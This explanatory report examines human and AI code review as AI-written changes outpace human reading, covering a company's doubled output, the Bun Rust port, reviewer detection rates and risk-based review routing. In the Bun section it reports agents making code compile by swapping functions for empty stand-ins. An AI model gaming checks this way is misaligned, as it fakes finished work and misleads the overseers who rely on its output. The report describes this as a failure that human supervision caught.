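The detection rates for human-written code come from reviewers who had time to read it. AI models can produce changes faster than a team can read them. Some companies have responded by reading less closely, having other AI models do part of the review, or relying on checks that don't require anyone to read the code.

### A company that doubled its output

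In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by He, Agarwal and colleagues, follows the company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
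| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in a typical pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company as a whole opened 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. Nearly all the extra reviews were approvals without a comment, which roughly doubled per reviewer and don't show whether anyone read the code.

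Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and engineers were hardly more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

The study's evidence on output is much stronger than its evidence on review. He and colleagues estimated how much AI raised output by comparing the change in each developer's monthly pull requests after they started using AI with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. They could not do this for AI review because everyone got it at about the same time. The evidence that less human review did no visible harm is therefore mostly a before-and-after comparison at one company.

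One possible explanation is that the AI reviewers caught what people would have caught. Or the human comments may never have prevented many reverts, since about half of all pull requests already went through on a silent approval before the target. The AI models also improved during the study, so the changes may have contained fewer errors to begin with.

A less comforting possibility is that developers fixed more errors with new changes instead of reverting the faulty ones. He and colleagues estimated that a developer's bug fixes grew 2.6-fold while all their pull requests grew 1.8-fold, but could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or new ones. Part of the rise may not be real, because they classified pull requests by title, and AI tools write titles more uniformly than people do.

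The measures also miss a lot of damage. A count of reverts leaves out silent damage, and the researchers looked for bug fixes only within two weeks of a merge, so they would have missed a bug like the billing mistake, which took six weeks to surface. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they do not rule out slower or less visible harm. Even if the share of bad changes stayed the same, 3.1 times as many changes would mean about three times as many bad ones each month.

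### More changes and less attention

The number of errors that get past review is a product:

escaped errors = changes × errors per change × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a team's changes contain 100 errors a month and its reviewers find 60%, so they miss 40. If the volume doubles and the hurried reviewers find only 40%, they miss 120 of 200 errors, three times as many as before. To still miss only 40, they would have to find 80%, the top of the usual range for a full team inspection, or 87% if the volume grew to 3.1 times the original.

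Better models could offset this. If errors per change fell by two-thirds, escaped errors would return to 40. METR's time horizons triple in about six months, so a fall that large is conceivable within a year, provided developers don't use the improvement to delegate larger and harder changes.

Nobody has measured the drop from 60% to 40%, but reviewers seem to be paying less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counts human comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with detectable AI use and to 46% for the others. The share of pull requests without detectable AI use that got any review stayed at about 80%, so a company that tracked only this share would have missed the decline in comments. Part of the decline may have a harmless cause, such as code getting longer without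 needing more comments.

Long changes are also a problem. Kraishan found that the typical pull request by Claude Code changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people. At 300 lines an hour, reading 495 lines takes about 100 minutes, which is longer than reviewers in the Cisco study could stay effective. Claude Code's pull requests also waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review, compared with one to four hours for the other agents.

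### A program ported faster than anyone could read it

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how AI agents translated it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model used for the translation.

The original code had 535,496 lines. At 300 lines an hour, one person working full-time would need 1,785 hours, or about 45 weeks, to read it once. The change that Sumner merged added more than a million lines, which would take about 84 weeks. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, so keeping up would have taken 260 people reading at 300 lines an hour.

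The project relied mainly on tests instead. Bun's tests are written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both the old and new versions. On Linux, there were more than 60,000 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks. When the full suite first ran on the company's test servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 failed. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms.

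Two AI reviewers also examined each change. They saw only the change, not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and were told to assume it was wrong. Sumner also read a lot of the code next to the original and checked that the AI reviewers were noticing discrepancies. This supervision mattered because the agents at one stage made code compile by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, and Sumner had to change the reviewers' instructions to stop similar workarounds.

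By early July, eight weeks after the merge, users and developers had found 19 new faults, all since repaired. One came from a step that the original code performed inside a debugging check. Rust leaves such checks out of the finished program, so the step ran only in the version that developers use for debugging. Another was a temporary number that nobody replaced, which cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects had more than that. A third made Bun print the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr".

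Nineteen faults in a million lines is far fewer than the thousand or more implied by Panko's range for professional code after testing, which is 0.1% to 0.3% of lines. The comparison makes the port look better than it should, though, because the 19 include only new faults found within eight weeks. The port also fixed 128 bugs from the old version.

A port is about the best case for replacing reading the code with running tests, because the old program's output is the right answer for any input. Bun also already had an unusually large collection of tests. Most changes are meant to make a program do something new, so somebody has to decide what the right answer is.

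### People reviewing AI-written code

Little experimental evidence exists on how well people find errors in AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists controlled studies of reviewers' fatigue and automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily) among the research still needed.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tests whether people read code differently when they think an AI model wrote it. Participants reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each, into which the researchers had inserted faults, while a device tracked their eyes. Some participants saw certain passages labelled as AI-generated, and others saw the same passages without the label. The label led people to spend more time reviewing but not to look more critically. Humans had written all the code, so the experiment measures the effect of the label, not how hard it is to spot mistakes made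 by AI models.

Field data fit the finding about time. At the company that doubled its output, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than the same author's other pull requests of similar size, and they drew about 9% more comments. Reviewers there had less time for every change, but they did not approve AI-written changes faster than others.

Giving reviewers an AI assistant does not clearly help them find serious errors. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews along with the code. They found more minor problems, but they did not find more of the severe ones or save any time. The AI reviews drew their attention to what the AI had noticed.

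Meta has tried asking engineers to review their own changes with AI help. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) reports that the company tracks how many defects are traced to changes reviewed this way. But engineers opted in, so any difference in defects between these changes and others could reflect who volunteered.

### How much AI reviewers find

To test AI reviewers, Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 real bugs from open-source projects and gave each reviewer the pull requests that introduced them. Human reviewers had pointed out half of the bugs before the merge and missed the other half, which needed a later fix. The best AI reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, mentioned the bug among its five most important comments in 71.9% of cases. Five months earlier, the best score from the same family of models was 47.7%.

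The researchers also report that people found 50% of the bugs and that people and AI together would find 82.1%. The 50% follows from how the researchers chose the bugs, so neither figure measures human skill. The AI reviewer found 64.2% of the bugs that people had missed, which is a more useful result. It might do worse on code that is not public. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test on 800 bugs from a large company's own code, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Fewer of those bugs were visible in the change, and more required knowledge of the rest of the system. AI reviewers also missed more bugs in large changes, where human readers most need help.

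Every pull request in the test contained a bug, and the test scored only whether the AI found it, so there is no false-alarm rate. The best AI reviewer made about six comments per pull request. Some of the comments that didn't identify the bug may have been valid, but someone would have to read them all to find out.

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured false alarms using 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but stronger tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong and 35 correct. Three current models reviewed each change at several effort settings.

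| Model and setting | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes rejected | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 67% | 6% | 4.4 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | 45% | 6% | 12 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low effort | 65% | 6% | 2.3 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, high effort | 49% | 9% | 4.7 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, low effort | 78% | 6% | 0.2 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, high effort | 51% | 11% | 0.8 cents |

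Even the best setting rejected only 55% of the wrong changes, whereas an older model found 71.9% of bugs in the study by Yang and colleagues. The rate was probably lower here because the ordinary tests had already removed the obvious errors. If one in six incoming changes is wrong, as Shen and colleagues estimate for Django, about one in eleven of the changes Opus accepts at high effort would still be wrong.

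The true detection rate could be higher. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the stronger test may have demanded something the original request never asked for, so accepting them may have been right. An AI model made that judgement, and it was sure that the request required the tested behaviour in only six cases. (Shen's company makes a tool that uses AI reviewers in this way, so the unflattering result is at least not self-serving.)

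An AI review costs several cents, which is trivial next to the cost of an engineer's time, and AI reviewers do not get tired. The study of the company that doubled its output comes closest to showing whether they reduce later damage. Yang and colleagues also cite an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, in which developers acted on many automated comments but complained that some were wrong or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer to close.

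### Shared blind spots

A team might hope to make up for a mediocre reviewer by adding a second one. If each finds 60% of errors and their misses are independent, only 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of errors get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 40% still get through and the second review was a waste. Between these extremes, the share that escapes is

0.16 + 0.24 × *r*

where *r* is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. With a correlation of 0.5, 28% of errors escape.

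Having the same model review a change twice seems to add little. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Opus's reviews and got the same verdict every time. With so few repeats, the true share of changed verdicts could be as high as 16%.

Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tested whether using a different model for the second review catches more errors. An AI model, apparently Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 30 documents, scripts and pieces of code, and five errors were planted in each. Two fresh reviews by the same model together found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%, which cuts the share of missed errors by about a quarter.

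The difference between the models may not explain the mixed pair's result. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than that pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. A weaker model from another company was no better than the original model reviewing its own work. Song also discarded one set of results whose origin was uncertain, but it was not part of the comparison of pairs.

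Choosing a different model cannot remove blind spots caused by missing information. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that an AI reviewer with no separate statement of what the code should do can only check the code against itself. In the billing case, a reviewer who saw only the script and the request would not have known about the blank plans, but a person or AI able to query the live table might have counted them.

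Human programmers can also fail together. Nogueira and colleagues note that those in Knight and Leveson's experiment did so partly because they interpreted an ambiguous specification in the same way. Still, people and AI models seem to overlook somewhat different things. In Yang and colleagues' data, people were relatively better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, while AI reviewers were relatively better at spotting severe bugs and reliability problems. A person and an AI model may therefore make a better pair than two AI models.

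### Checks that need no reader

Automated tests are the most common substitute for reading the code, but they miss problems nobody thought to test for. Shen and colleagues found that stronger tests rejected 18.6% of 14,446 AI-written changes that had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests. In their own sample, some of those rejections were too strict.

A rehearsal runs the change on a copy of the live system first. The isolated check in the auction experiment, which caught about two-thirds of the operators' mistakes, worked on a similar principle. A rehearsal misses faults that arise from differences between the copy and the live system, as well as any wrong result that nobody looks at.

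The argument for the remaining checks rests on simple calculations and individual incidents, not on measured reductions in damage.

In a staged release, a company sends a change to, say, 1% of its customers and continues only if the measurements stay normal. Suppose monitoring notices a given fault at this stage 70% of the time. The expected share of customers affected is then

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 100% = 30.7%

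Shrinking the first stage to 0.1% of customers barely helps, as the result is still 30.1%. Raising the chance of noticing the fault to 95% cuts the result to 6%. The benefit therefore depends mostly on what the company measures and how long it waits. In a one-hour stage, for example, the company cannot notice that an invoice due at the end of the month is missing.

Automatic rollback returns a system to its previous version when errors rise. Its speed matters when changes arrive faster than people can watch them, but it works only when a fault causes a visible symptom. Like a revert, it restores only the program. Autumn's staff found that it can also get stuck.

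Narrow access, such as a token that cannot delete anything, doesn't require anyone to foresee the error, but the limit has to be technical. During the Bun port, agents sharing one copy of the code ran commands that interfered with each other's unsaved work. Sumner dealt with this by forbidding the commands in the agents' instructions. But later tests used up the machine's memory and disk, and these needed what Sumner calls "stronger isolation than 'please'", meaning limits enforced by the operating system. The machine still crashed several times.

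Requiring confirmation before an irreversible step adds a brief human check. It helps if the person checks what the command will affect, but someone who confirms fifty commands a day may stop checking. A delay depends less on someone paying attention at the time. Railway waits 48 hours before permanently removing a deleted volume, so a deletion that nobody noticed when the agent made it can still be reversed if somebody notices within that time.

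Three of the earlier cases suggest how much these checks differ in what they would catch. The entries are judgements, except for Honeycomb's, because Honeycomb did run its migration on smaller databases first.

| Check | Billing migration | PocketOS deletion | Honeycomb table lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on small, made-up data | Miss it | Never run | Miss it |
| Rehearsal on a full-size copy | Catches it if someone also runs the invoices | Never run | Probably catches it |
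| Staged release | Misses it unless a stage includes a month-end | Does not apply | Missed it on the smaller databases |
| Automatic rollback | No symptom to react to | Cannot restore the data | Might shorten the outage |
| Narrow access | No help, since the script needed that table | Prevents it | No help |
| Confirmation | No help, since the employee meant to delete the column | Prevents it if someone checks the target | No help |
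| 48-hour delay on deletions | Too short | Keeps the data recoverable | No help |

None of these practices reliably stops the billing mistake, because the script did what the employee asked, on the right table, with the right permissions. Renaming the old column and deleting it only after a few billing cycles would have been easy and would have limited the damage.

### Choosing what people read

If people can't read every change, they can read the ones most likely to do damage. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a month. Ten can charge customers' cards, and each has an 11% chance of doing damage. The other 90 affect little-used reports, and each has a 0.2% chance. These chances come from the worked estimate for a 2% error rate, assuming that half of effective errors do damage in the first group and one in a hundred in the second.

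Without review, the team can expect about 1.3 damaging changes a month. If one person reads all 100 changes and finds 30% of the errors, they prevent about 0.38 damaging changes. Reading only the ten risky changes prevents 0.33, or 86% as much for a tenth of the reading. The team could use some of the time saved to have four people inspect those ten. If together they find 70% of the errors, they prevent 0.77 damaging changes, twice as many as one person reading everything, with 40 individual readings instead of 100.

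*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that the length of code changes at Meta grew by 105.9% over a year, while the number per developer rose by 51%. The company built a system called RADAR to decide which changes can go live without a human reviewer. RADAR rules out certain kinds of change, uses a trained model to estimate the risk of the rest, and then runs an AI review and automated checks. It has examined more than 535,000 changes and let more than 331,000 of them through.

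Those changes were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents on live systems a fiftieth as often. At that rate, all 331,000 would cause about as many incidents as 6,600 other changes. This is good evidence that RADAR can separate safe changes from risky ones, but it doesn't show that RADAR reviews as well as people do. RADAR picks the easy cases, which might have caused even fewer incidents if a person had reviewed them.

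Sorting by risk fails when a dangerous change looks safe. The billing migration had three commands and came from a routine request, so a rule based on length would have let it through. Seniority is a poor guide too, because the experts in the auction experiment also made mistakes. The sign-off rule that Amazon reportedly planned, and denies having, has this weakness. It is better to sort changes by what they can do. For example, if every migration had to go to a person, someone would at least have read the billing script.

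A company can also test its sorting by sending a random 1% of the "safe" changes to careful human reviewers. For Meta, that would have been about 3,300 changes. Any errors the reviewers found would show what the automatic checks had been missing, including mistakes that had not yet done damage.
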